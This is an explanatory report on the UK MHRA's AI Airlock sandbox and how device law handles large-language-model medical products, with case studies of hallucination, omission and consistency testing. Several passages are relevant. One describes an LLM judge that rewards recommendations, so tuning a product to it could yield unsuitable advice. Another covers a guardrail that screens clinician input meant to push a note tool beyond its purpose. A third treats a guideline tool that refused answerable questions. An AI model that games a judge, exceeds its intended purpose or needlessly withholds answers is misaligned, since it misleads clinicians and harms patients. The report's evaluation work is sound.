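# The MHRA AI Airlock and the regulation of large language model medical devices

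## The sandbox and the device law it tests

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox for medical products that use artificial intelligence. In a sandbox, a regulator and developers try out new products under controlled conditions and look for places where existing rules are unclear or do not work. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United Kingdom, launched the Airlock in spring 2024. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* overview page, eleven developers have since completed testing in two phases.

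Six of the eleven brought products built on large language models, AI that writes text. These products fit awkwardly into device law because they can state falsehoods fluently, answer the same question differently on different days, and produce advice their makers never planned for. They also change whenever the underlying model changes.

### What makes software a medical device

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. They cover any instrument, software or other article that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. AI software with such a purpose is called "AI as a medical device", or AIaMD.

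Almost everything in this scheme depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker claims for it on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. Using software in a hospital does not make it a medical device, and neither does building it with a particular technology. The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) gives two examples of ambient voice technology, which is software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The first product summarises the conversation for the clinician to check, and it is not a medical device. The second has identical functions but is a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A maker who prints "not for diagnosis" on a product but hints at diagnosis in the sales material still has a medical device.

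Once a product counts as a device, its intended purpose also determines its risk class. The four general classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a Class I device can usually certify it alone. According to the government's *Guidance on Class I medical devices*, that means confirming the class, checking the product against the law's essential requirements, carrying out a clinical evaluation, preparing technical documentation and signing a declaration of conformity. The maker then applies the UKCA mark, which shows that the device complies with the rules in Great Britain. An outside assessor called an Approved Body must certify devices in Class IIa or above. According to the NHS Innovation Service's *Regulation* page, the MHRA designates these bodies, but the bodies issue the certificates.

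The intended purpose then determines how much evidence the maker needs. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the MHRA asks makers to state what the software does, for which patients, who uses it and where. In one example, the maker of a product that detects diabetic eye disease describes the patients as people with diabetes, but the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. If a statement doesn't limit the population, the MHRA assumes the largest one possible, so this maker must either show that the product works for everyone with diabetes or narrow the claim. The guidance offers a narrower version, which names trained optometrists as the users, early-stage disease as the target and a minimum performance of 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy eyes that the product classifies correctly). More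 generally, if no trial could show that a device does what its statement claims, the statement is probably wrong.

After launch, the maker must monitor the device's safety and performance, which is called post-market surveillance. Amendments in 2024 strengthened these duties. Under this law, they apply only to products that meet the definition of a device.

### The chain applied to a note-taking tool

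TORTUS, for example, is a British tool that transcribes consultations and drafts notes and letters. During the Airlock, its maker had declared it a Class I device, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. That classification depends on two rules. Rule 12 places active devices, which include software, in Class I unless another rule applies. Rule 10 covers devices that "allow direct diagnosis" and places them in Class IIa. Under MHRA guidance, software allows direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself, if it supplies decisive information for making one, or if its maker claims it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks.

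When a patient describes tiredness and breathlessness, a tool that writes down those symptoms is documenting the consultation. If the maker adds a feature that estimates the probability of anaemia, and intends doctors to rely on the estimate when they choose treatment, the tool supplies decisive information and belongs in Class IIa. The maker now needs an Approved Body. It also needs evidence that the estimates are accurate, because proof that the notes match the conversation does not show this.

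On 24 June 2026 Scarlet, an Approved Body, certified TORTUS in Class IIa, as TORTUS (2026) announced. The certificate describes a "clinical decision support tool" that assists clinicians in the diagnostic pathway and does not independently diagnose. On 29 July the MHRA published its guidance on ambient voice technology, under which tools that solely transcribe, summarise, draft letters or match clinical codes to terms spoken aloud are not medical devices. A documentation tool like the one TORTUS's maker had put in Class I would now fall outside device law, provided its maker claimed nothing more for it. Adding diagnostic support to such a tool could therefore take it straight from having no duties under device law to needing outside assessment.

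The ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, they argue that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products without training for the task. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA sent to hospitals on the same day, gives users that job by requiring them to review and approve any output before relying on it for patient care. The letter also tells hospitals to check whether new functions alter a product's legal status. The classification rules may change too. A draft amendment to the regulations contains a more detailed set that expressly addresses software, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*.

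### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

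A patient might tell her doctor that she takes ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, without either of them mentioning the dose. After the model drafting the note writes "takes ramipril", it assigns high probabilities to doses because medical notes very often give one at this point. The probabilities might be 50% for 5 mg, 30% for 10 mg and 20% for moving on without a dose. If the software picks a dose, the note contains a hallucination, a plausible statement that nothing in the source supports. The invented dose reads like a real one because the same calculation produces both.

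The example also shows why models are non-deterministic, meaning they can give different outputs for the same input. The software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so one run of the same recording may yield 5 mg and the next 10 mg. Developers can lower a setting called temperature so that the software picks the most likely token nearly every time. The output is then more consistent but not necessarily correct. In this example, the most likely continuation is still an invented dose, so the model would give that dose nearly every time.

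### Why rules for fixed devices fit badly

Many concepts in device law were developed for products that are "static and functionally deterministic", in the words of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). A blood pressure monitor is a good example. It gives nearly the same reading whenever the cuff pressure is the same, so the manufacturer can measure its error in bench tests and state it. The monitor reports only what it was designed to measure, and next year's units will work like this year's unless the manufacturer redesigns them.

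A language model undermines each of these assumptions. A model that answers a question correctly in testing may answer it wrongly later, and free text rarely has a single right version to compare it with. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) found that manufacturers' risk management standards offer no agreed way to account for hallucination or non-determinism. If the text enters a patient's record, separate health and social care legislation on the accuracy of those records also applies.

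Intended purpose is a harder problem because it is based on the maker's claims, even though the risk to the patient depends on what the model writes. A note-taking tool can add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, though its maker never meant it to. Under the MHRA's 2026 guidance, unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose. The MHRA still expects makers to design products that behave consistently with the stated purpose, but the guidance does not specify how consistent they must be. The agency also expects makers to address known hazards, such as hallucination, through design before relying on warnings.

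Frequent changes to a product are also hard to regulate under existing law. The test of whether a modification is significant enough to need a fresh assessment suits occasional redesigns, but the maker of a language model product may revise its written instructions to the model every few weeks, and an outside supplier may replace the model itself. Surveillance rules rest on the assumption that a change in performance is a discrete event that somebody will notice. The idea of harm also needs to be broadened, because the classification rules have historically concentrated on physical injury, whereas a faulty summary causes harm later, through the decision of a clinician who trusted it.

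### How the Airlock works

The Airlock tests these difficulties on actual products. The pilot ran until March 2025 and drew about 40 applications. The MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five. One developer went into administration and withdrew, leaving four completed case studies. For the second phase, the MHRA chose seven candidates from 51 applicants. That phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, although some testing and analysis continued into May. The MHRA opened a third phase in October 2026.

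The language model products were these, as the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* describe them:

- **SmartGuideline** (pilot), by AutoMedica, answers clinicians' questions from a fixed library of national clinical guidance.
- **Philips's AutoImpression** (pilot) drafts the "impression", the part of a radiology report that gives the referring doctor the key findings.
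- **OncoFlow** (pilot) helps cancer teams prepare a management plan for each patient, starting with breast cancer.
- **TORTUS** (second phase) writes up consultations.
- **Nu** (second phase), by the digital healthcare company Numan, is a health coach that may come to explain users' blood test results.
- **Safe Summarisation** (second phase), by NHS England, condenses the notes from a hospital stay into one summary for clinicians or families.

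The remaining pilot product monitored other companies' AI, and the other four in the second phase analysed medical images.

Candidates worked in up to three settings. Simulations were workshops where regulators, clinicians, patan representatives, technical experts and the developers talked through scenarios. Because no product had to run, simulations suited ideas still in development. In virtual testing, the developer ran the product on real or synthetic data in a controlled computing environment.

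In the pilot, the third setting, real-world testing, meant running a product alongside normal hospital work on anonymised patient data, with nobody using the output to make decisions about patients. For the second phase, the MHRA defines the term as the use of retrospective or synthetic data. Despite the name, neither is a clinical investigation, which is a formal study of a device's safety and performance in patients. TORTUS and Safe Summarisation went through all three settings. Numan took part only in a workshop, so the findings about Nu are the opinions of informed people who discussed it, not measurements of what it does.

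Developers ran the virtual and real-world tests on their own products, so the measurements come from organisations with a stake in the results. They also paid for the studies, sourced the data and, in the pilot, supplied the virtual environments. MHRA staff wrote the test plans with the developers, advised during the work, organised the workshops and searched the existing rules for gaps. In the second phase, each developer wrote up its own case study, and the MHRA drew its wider conclusions from those accounts and the workshop discussions. Testing in that phase lasted about five months, though the Airlock's technical experts thought six to twelve would be more suitable.

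Joining the Airlock does not give a product regulatory approval. For the pilot, the MHRA looked for products that might benefit patients, were innovative, were ready to test and presented a regulatory challenge. None of these criteria required proof of safety, and the last meant that a product got in partly because its position under the rules was unsettled. Candidates signed terms that were not legally binding. TORTUS still had to obtain its certificate from an Approved Body, and in its notes to journalists the company asks them not to call the product "MHRA-certified". Bad results also need cautious reading. According to a disclaimer on the Philips case study, the findings imply no deficiency in the product and place no new requirements on the company.

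The reports have similarly limited standing, since the MHRA says that neither its programme reports nor its workshop reports are formal guidance. Even formal MHRA guidance generally creates no legally enforceable duties and only sets out the agency's current thinking. A developer who copies a test method from an Airlock case study has no assurance that an Approved Body will accept the results.

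## How the pilot tested for hallucinated, missing and varying answers

The pilot's most direct test of hallucination came from AutoMedica, whose product SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from national guidance. A reviewer can check the model's answers against the published guidance. Philips and OncoFlow worked on reports about individual patients, which are harder to check, and Philips tried using another language model to do much of the checking.

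### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a GP wants to know when to refer a patient with a venous leg ulcer. A general-purpose model might answer from old guidance or another country's. SmartGuideline first searches a fixed library of guidelines, knowledge summaries and patient leaflets from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main author of clinical guidelines in the UK. The library also includes some drug entries from the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard reference on medicines. The software then passes the relevant text and the question to a language model, which writes an answer that cites its sources. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

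AutoMedica stores the library as a knowledge graph, a database that records items and the relationships between them. SmartGuideline withholds an answer if the search finds nothing relevant, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. To make answers repeatable, AutoMedica also set the model to always choose the most likely next token, a method called greedy decoding.

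Even with these measures, the system can give a wrong answer. The search can return the wrong passage, and the model can misstate the right one or leave out a condition that matters.

### What the two rounds of testing found

AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024 that had no access to the library. Licensed UK doctors each received a random question from NICE guidance or the BNF and got an answer from one of the two systems without knowing which. Human reviewers then checked every output.

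| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First round, major hallucinations | 0 of 333 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| First round, omissions | 35 of 333 (10.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Later round, all hallucinations | 0 of 436 | 23 of 436 (5.3%) |
| Later round, omissions | 5 of 436 (1.1%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The first-round figures are those the MHRA gave for its February 2025 workshop. The MHRA's later pilot report gives SmartGuideline's first-round total as 413, which lowers the omission rate to 8.5%. This may be the total for both systems, attributed to SmartGuideline by mistake, since 333 and 80 add up to 413.

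The word "major" comes from CREOLA, a framework for grading errors in clinical text. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. An invented drug dose would usually qualify, while an invented detail about the patient's journey to the surgery would not. According to TORTUS's *CREOLA* page, the framework came from the company behind the TORTUS note-taking tool. It was built for consultation notes, but AutoMedica used its definition for a different task.

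A tool can give 333 answers without a hallucination and still have a true rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of 333 clean answers is (1 − *p*)³³³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.9%. A tool that produced nine major hallucinations in every 1,000 answers would therefore still pass a test of this size about one time in twenty. The upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of clean answers, so for the later round's 436 it is about 0.7%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 answers without a failure.

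AutoMedica designed the study to compare SmartGuideline with GPT-4o, not to settle that question. It expected no hallucinations from SmartGuideline and hallucinations in about 5% of GPT-4o's answers, and calculated that 203 answers per system would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The results of both rounds support the claim that SmartGuideline hallucinates less than GPT-4o relying only on its training. They do not establish whether SmartGuideline hallucinates rarely enough for clinical use, which depends on how often clinicians would catch the errors.

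The comparison also favours SmartGuideline in two ways. The test questions came from the same kinds of sources as its library, whereas clinicians on a ward will ask things that no guideline covers. And 12 of GPT-4o's 23 later hallucinations involved what AutoMedica calls faithfulness errors, where the information was correct but the source material did not support it. A model without the library was likely to make these errors. Seven of the 23 involved factual errors and eight cited the wrong guideline; some answers had more than one type of error. AutoMedica did not divide the 23 into major and minor, so the fall from 7.5% to 5.3% does not show that GPT-4o did better the second time.

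It is also unclear whether both systems faced the same questions. They cannot have faced all the same questions in the first round, because one system had 333 tests and the other had 80. For the later round, the MHRA's summary refers to 436 questions, which suggests a shared set, but it also describes doctors receiving questions at random and using one system or the other. If the sets differed, one system could have received harder questions by chance. That could hardly explain a gap of 23 to zero, but it could explain the smaller difference in omissions, which was five to three.

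### Why SmartGuideline refused questions it could answer

AutoMedica counted an omission when a system gave no response, or a response that the information was unavailable, even though the library contained everything needed to answer. The early version of SmartGuideline often omitted answers, partly because it could search only NICE guidelines while many of the questions concerned drugs. Its strict safety rules also made it sensitive to small changes in wording. Adding BNF drug data improved its performance markedly, and by the later round the difference from GPT-4o was no longer statistically significant. Some omissions remained. SmartGuideline could list the "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers, but it gave no response to a question about the "referral criteria".

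The workshop participants compared the trade-off between hallucinated and missing answers to the one between sensitivity and specificity in a diagnostic test. A maker can tell the model to answer only when the retrieved text closely matches the question, which blocks some invented answers but also some good ones. Loosening the rule lets more of both through. However, a better library and better handling of questions can reduce one error without increasing the other. SmartGuideline's omissions fell from 10.5% to 1.1%, and no hallucinations appeared in the tests.

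The severity of omissions is disputed. AutoMedica scored its results under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, by multiplying likelihood by severity. SmartGuideline scored 2, a low risk, and GPT-4o scored 9, a high one. AutoMedica gave omissions the lowest severity score because a system that produces no text gives the clinician nothing to act on. Participants at the workshop argued that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination, especially when the clinician does not know it is missing.

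Both positions make sense once we separate refusals from incomplete answers. When a GP reads that the tool lacks the information, she can open the guideline herself, though this takes some time. But if she receives four of five referral criteria, she has no reason to look for the fifth. AutoMedica's definition covers only refusals, so the 1.1% excludes incomplete answers, which are probably more dangerous.

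CREOLA does count missing details. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 notes, sentence by sentence, against the transcripts of the consultations. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences of the notes and judged 84 of them (44%) major. The notes also left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions (17%) were major. Major omissions therefore outnumbered major hallucinations, even though a much smaller share of omissions were major.

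### Does the same question get the same answer?

To measure repeatability, AutoMedica put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each and compared the 10,000 answers. The wording varied a good deal, but the general meaning stayed much the same. BLEU and ROUGE, which measure shared words and phrases, were 0.58 and 0.69, where 1 means identical text. Two measures of similarity in meaning, which convert each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, were 94% and 97%.

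The MHRA describes these outputs as "consistent, deterministic", which is too strong because a deterministic system would give the same answer word for word each time. Average similarity of meaning is also not a safe measure of what clinicians care about. Two answers that differ only in recommending 5 mg or 10 mg of a drug would probably score as near matches because they share almost all their words. Asgari and colleagues similarly say that such measures miss the medical context that makes a phrase important. A more useful test would extract the doses, thresholds and recommended actions from all ten answers and count how often they differ. AutoMedica had planned a further comparison of meaning using GPT-4o but postponed it because of the cost.

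Testing is more informative when answers are consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. If answers to a question hardly vary, one correct answer is good evidence that the next will be correct too. If they vary a lot, the maker has to ask each question many times, as NHS England later did with 500 repeated runs of Safe Summarisation.

### Three tiers of use and an agreed error rate

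Participants in the MHRA's workshop on 28 February 2025 discussed SmartGuideline's first results and hallucination more widely, though lack of time kept them from discussing non-determinism. Some proposed sorting uses of language models into three tiers:

- **No-go areas**, where an error could have severe consequences and a model should never work without human oversight.
- **Caution zones**, such as clinical documentation and summaries, where a model can work under close supervision.
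- **Safe zones**, such as administration, help with research and patient engagement, where the risk is relatively low.

The scheme draws attention to the setting, which an error rate alone omits. But its categories are loose: "patient engagement" could mean an appointment reminder or a chatbot that discusses chest pain. The middle tier also relies on supervisors noticing mistakes, and participants at the same workshop heard that even experienced reviewers miss them. Participants worried most about faithfulness errors, because an answer that is true but comes from the model's general knowledge looks normal and can take a product beyond its intended purpose.

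Participants also suggested that makers set a maximum acceptable hallucination rate before approval, then watch for changes once the product was in use. They proposed no figure, but they wanted any measure to reflect clinical importance as well as frequency. A limit on hallucinations would need a matching limit on omissions. The version of SmartGuideline tested in the first round would have met any hallucination threshold that its test could measure, yet it failed to answer one question in ten.

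In the pilot's recommendations, the MHRA favours guidance that encourages retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It also wants developers to repeat their safety tests in full after adjusting a model, in case omissions or other errors have increased.

### Retrieval in other systems

Academic studies of the same task support both AutoMedica's main finding and its critics' main worry. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAG system built on 300 NICE guidelines, split into 10,195 passages. In a test with 7,901 machine-written questions, the best search method ranked the right passage first for 81% of questions and in the top ten for 99.1%. The researchers then measured how far the source text supported the claims in answers to 70 further questions. One model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 34.8% without retrieval and 99.5% with it.

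Seven NHS clinicians also reviewed the answers to those 70 questions. They rated the system 98.7% accurate when it used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, but each clinician marked an average of one answer unsafe. With o4-mini, the average was three. Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete, such as a list of cancer screening criteria with some missing. Under AutoMedica's definition, these would not count as omissions, because the system did respond. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether their system refused questions that the guidelines could not answer.

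In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested methods in which the model selects text from a guideline instead of writing its own answer. In one method, the model reads a guideline with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines, which ordinary software then prints, so the model cannot invent text. Another asks the model to copy out the smallest safe set of sentences. Clinicians on the research team judged both on 96 questions about acute hospital care. Even with invented text ruled out, there was still a trade-off between saying too much and too little. The line-number method produced no major omissions, but 29% of its answers contained unnecessary material. The minimal method added less unnecessary material but had major omissions in 16.7% of answers. In one answer about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, it gave the core treatment but left out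 the stomach-protecting drug and the cardiology follow-up.

OncoFlow's developers expected rule-based software to be easier to explain and language models to perform better. They tested both, along with a hybrid, on breast cancer records from Barts Health NHS Trust, which supplied 9,000 pathology and 3,000 radiology reports. The rules handled dates and numbers but failed on more complex findings, while the best language model extracted clinical details with up to 90% accuracy. The developers added RAG to match patients to treatments, and the system found the relevant NICE and European guidelines 92% of the time. It still hallucinated at a rate of 3.4%, so retrieval does not guarantee a clean record like SmartGuideline's. To explain its results, OncoFlow, which is designed for cancer teams, had the model set out its reasoning and used SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each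 input, such as tumour size, influenced an output. Of 16 clinicians surveyed, 75% called it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, but a survey of preferences cannot show whether the explanations helped anyone spot a wrong recommendation.

### Philips's synthetic radiology reports

Philips had a different problem, a shortage of suitable test data. A fair test of AutoImpression, which drafts a report's impression from its findings, needs reports that cover many conditions and kinds of patient, but existing collections contain too few abnormal findings for some groups. The company therefore explored whether a language model could write the missing reports. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) presents this approach as a possible answer to scarce data.

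Philips created 4,000 synthetic reports using MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston. It gave a language model real reports and told it to keep the layout, scan type and reason for the scan, but invent different findings. A model then wrote impressions for both the real and synthetic reports, with instructions to leave out normal findings and highlight serious abnormalities and any follow-up.

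A good synthetic report should sound like a real one without repeating its content. Philips compared the content by using software to extract the standard diagnostic codes from each report. Several codes appeared only in the synthetic set, which suggested that the model had added variety. Scores for similarity in medical meaning mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is a match. Two radiologists scored 20 pairs of reports, and one said it was impossible to tell the real from the synthetic.

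The radiologists' scores were a weak standard for checking the automated ones, however. Philips found no significant positive correlation between the radiologists' two sets of scores, and the radiologists tended to disagree on how professional the language of the real reports was (a correlation of −0.52). The sample may have been too small, or the radiologists may have needed more training in the scoring system. When Philips averaged their scores, the measure of medical meaning had no statistically significant relationship with their view of clinical similarity. Sounding real is also not enough, because a synthetic report can read well and still combine findings that no actual patient would have.

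### A language model as judge

Philips used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, because no team of radiologists could read thousands of impressions in a short pilot. The judge rated each impression from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the findings supported the impression's statements). Because an LLM judge can also give the same impression different scores, Philips ran each evaluation ten times and measured the spread.

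Two radiologists then reviewed the judge's scores on 70 impressions, giving 140 verdicts for each quality. They agreed with the judge on clarity in 84% of cases, on groundedness in 78%, on accuracy in 75% and on completeness in 65%. The judge was therefore weakest at detecting omissions, which were also a problem for the guideline systems.

Part of the disagreement came from definitions. If a report describes a lung nodule and a broken rib, an impression that mentions only the nodule is grounded but incomplete, yet the judge tended to lower its groundedness score too. The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. The radiologists objected to some of these recommendations, including ones for surgery, which a radiologist would not normally make. Tuning a product to score well with this judge could therefore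 lead it to give more unsuitable advice.

Philips also planted errors in reports to see whether the judge would catch them. It altered 20 real and 20 synthetic reports in five ways each, for example by swapping left and right or one organ for another, which made 200 faulty reports. A parallel test used changes that the judge should ignore. These were the project's most useful experiments because the right verdict was known in advance, but the pilot report gives no detection rate for either. The MHRA concludes only that the judge needs to get better at identifying clinically significant errors. Philips also did not have time to assess AutoImpression's clinical accuracy, so the pilot produced no hallucination rate for the product.

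More broadly, the MHRA is concerned that testing can be circular. When one language model writes the test data, another summarises it and a third marks the summary, all three may have the same blind spots, and a high score may reflect their similarity. The pilot's language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had also been trained on the MIMIC-IV records on which Philips based the tests.

Lewis and colleagues found different limits in their own judge. It penalised a correct answer about thyroid tests because it misread the guideline's indentation. More seriously, it did not measure completeness, so it missed the incomplete answers that clinicians had marked unsafe. The researchers attribute this failure to the metric's design and think a better metric could fix it.

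The main argument for using models as judges is scale. Asgari and colleagues consider human review of large amounts of text too expensive to sustain, and suggest that a model do the first screening while clinicians inspect a sample. Some of that sample has to come from outputs the judge passed, because clinicians who look only at flagged outputs will never see the errors the judge misses.

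## Keeping a language model within its intended purpose

Two candidates in the Airlock's second phase examined how language models can go beyond a product's stated purpose. TORTUS measured how often its note-taking tool might do this, and Numan asked which new features would turn its health coach into a medical device.

### How TORTUS drafts and checks a note

TORTUS drafts a note from the transcript of a consultation, and the clinician must review it before adding it to the patient's record. The clinician can also type extra information into a context box, such as a rash that nobody mentioned. According to the company's case study in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), this Class I version is intended to produce clinical documents, not to replace a clinician's decisions about diagnosis, prescriptions, monitoring or treatment.

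The product has two safeguards. The Context Guardrail screens the clinician's typed context for instructions that conflict with the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The Shell checks the draft note against the transcript and the typed context. If neither supports a statement, the Shell deletes or rewrites it, then checks any rewritten version again.

If a patient describes a two-week cough and the draft adds that she has never smoked, when nobody mentioned smoking, the Shell should remove the addition. But it cannot correct errors in the transcript. Workshop participants gave the example of software transcribing "pain since CT" as "pain since C tea". A note that repeated this mistake would match the transcript and pass the check.

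### Entailment precision and scope drift

To score a note, TORTUS splits it into chunks. Entailment precision is the share of chunks that the transcript or the typed context supports, so a note with 39 supported chunks out of 40 scores 0.975.

Precision does not measure what a note leaves out. A note could still score 1 if it omitted half the consultation or if the Shell had deleted a true statement from it. TORTUS also calculates recall, which normally measures how much of the relevant material the note includes, but it reported only precision for this project. The results therefore cannot show whether the Shell reduces hallucinations but increases omissions, as SmartGuideline's strict early rules did.

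The company's second measure, scope drift, applies to the unsupported chunks. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answers three yes-or-no questions about each chunk: whether it would lead to a new or different diagnosis, whether it would lead someone to start, stop or change a medicine, and whether it could affect clinical decisions in any other way. The chunk counts as drift if any answer is yes.

TORTUS reports drift as a share of chunks and as a share of notes, and the two can differ widely. If the judge flags one chunk in a note of 40, drift is 2.5% at chunk level, but the whole note counts as having drift. Longer notes also have more chances to contain drift. If every chunk had an independent 3% chance of drift, 26% of ten-chunk notes would contain some, compared with 70% of 40-chunk notes.

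### What the two safeguards achieved

TORTUS had 493 consultations for the virtual tests, mostly simulated ones from public datasets, and used 100 in its main analysis. It ran them with each safeguard on and off, and added three kinds of typed text that its staff had written to change the model's behaviour.

For the real-world tests, TORTUS passed actual users' consultations through a parallel shadow system, which tried the same combinations of safeguards without changing the notes that clinicians received. The drift analysis covered 580 consultations and the precision analysis 1,745. The system neither stored the clinical data nor showed it to the company. This protected patients' privacy but prevented TORTUS's researchers from checking the scores against the notes.

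In the table, the share of unsupported chunks is one minus the average precision.

| Safeguards on | Notes with drift | Chunks with drift | Unsupported chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual: neither | 56% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Virtual: Context Guardrail only | 42% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Virtual: Shell only | 13% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Virtual: both | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Real use: neither | 39% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
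| Real use: Context Guardrail only | 30% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Real use: Shell only | 17% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Real use: both | 20% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The Shell worked in both settings. In real use, precision rose from 0.970 with neither safeguard to 0.989 with both, so unsupported text fell by almost two-thirds. In the virtual tests, it fell by about 90%. TORTUS acknowledges that simulated consultations lack the interruptions, overlapping speech and background noise of real ones.

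The Context Guardrail helped only in the virtual tests. TORTUS says this is because real users rarely try to manipulate the system, so the guardrail had little to block. The statistical analysis found no significant effect in real use, so the gap between 17% and 20% is not good evidence that the guardrail does harm.

The 30% for the guardrail alone is probably a misprint, so it probably doesn't show a benefit. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure follows from its percentage, and is 0.46 for 30% and 0.49 for 39%, but TORTUS gives 0.49 for both. The true rate was therefore probably close to 40%, which would also fit the almost unchanged share of chunks with drift.

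Notes had less drift when clinicians had typed in the context box, which they did in 15% of the consultations in the drift analysis. TORTUS attributes the lower drift to the extra source material, since more of the note then counts as supported. But clinicians chose when to add context, so those consultations may also have differed in other ways.

### Does unsupported text take the product outside its purpose?

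The MHRA's programme report cites the 39% figure as evidence that a language model without suitable controls can take a product beyond its intended purpose. One passage calls the finding "out-of-scope performance", and another calls it evidence of "possible" out-of-scope outputs. The more cautious wording is better because scope drift appears to measure little more than hallucination.

In real use with neither safeguard on, 3.0% of chunks were unsupported and 2.9% had drift. The samples differed, but the pattern was the same in the virtual tests, where turning on the Shell lowered the drift score by 2.76 and raised the precision score by 2.77 on the same transformed scale. These changes are almost equal and opposite. If the three questions separated harmless additions from clinically important ones, drift should be well below the total for unsupported text.

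In the virtual tests, drift is slightly higher than that total, which should be impossible because the judge receives only unsupported chunks. Inconsistent definitions may explain this. The typed context counts as support when precision is calculated, but TORTUS's description of the drift measure mentions only the transcript at this step.

Most of the text probably passes the judge's third question, since almost anything in a medical note could affect a decision. In one example, the judge flagged a note for recording advice that nobody had given, to seek help if symptoms worsened. In another, the note wrongly recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work. That error is serious because it could steer a doctor away from the right diagnosis, but it is a documentation failure, since the tool recorded a false history rather than offering a diagnosis of its own.

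The measure can also miss changes of purpose. If TORTUS added a feature that ranked a patient's symptoms by urgency, every symptom might come from the transcript, so drift could be zero. Yet the MHRA says that deliberate prioritisation of this kind may indicate an extended purpose.

TORTUS breaks drift down by type only for the virtual tests. With both safeguards on, 0.3% of notes had drift related to diagnosis, 1% had drift related to prescriptions and 12% had another kind. The 12% figure conflicts with the overall figure of 10% of notes with any drift. TORTUS points out that one note can have several types, which would explain why the parts add up to more than the total, but not why one part is larger than the total. Diagnostic drift was rare whichever figure is correct. If TORTUS ran all 100 consultations with each of the three kinds of typed text, 0.3% is one note in 300.

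The LLM judge's verdicts also need checking against those of clinicians. TORTUS had planned for clinicians to apply a checklist to a set of notes, to compare automated measures with human ratings. The workshop did not produce the checklist, which TORTUS completed later. The case study reports no clinician ratings of drift, and Appendix E, which covers the measure, contains only the judge's instructions. These tell the judge to assume that no clinician reviewed the text. The 39% therefore describes unreviewed drafts, and the share of signed notes with the same problems could be much lower.

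### Should errors change a product's classification?

TORTUS concludes that intended purpose alone may be too weak a basis for classifying these products. It argues that they can influence clinical decisions whatever their makers intend, and that drift moves its own tool into "Class IIa functional territory". The MHRA takes the opposite view in its July 2026 guidance, treating unintended outputs as faults to control, not as a new purpose. On this view, a note-taking tool that invents a diagnosis is faulty, like a blood pressure monitor that gives a wrong reading, but its purpose has not changed.

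The MHRA's approach is more workable for deciding a product's class. If hallucinations counted, a maker could not know the class until it had measured them, and a model update could change it. The drift results are also weak evidence for counting hallucinations, because little of the drift concerned diagnosis.

However, TORTUS does identify a real gap, because the rules do not specify when behaviour that a maker knowingly tolerates becomes part of what it intends. Language models are known to hallucinate, so anyone who releases one accepts some hallucination. The argument that hallucination is a matter for post-market surveillance is also weak where no Approved Body checks the monitoring, as in Class I, or where device law no longer requires any, as with tools that only write notes.

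The Royal College of Physicians makes a related objection to the July guidance. It argues that because so much depends on a product's stated purpose, similar technologies could face different rules depending on how companies market them. As a remedy, TORTUS proposes that all makers of ambient voice products consider a system for reducing hallucinations, though it sells such a product and so has an interest in that advice.

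### Numan's four versions of a health coach

Nu, Numan's chat-based coach, gives lifestyle advice to adults on the company's weight-loss programme, some of whom take obesity medication. A second language model, Aegis, reviews Nu's messages afterwards for safety. Numan does not consider either one a medical device in its current form.

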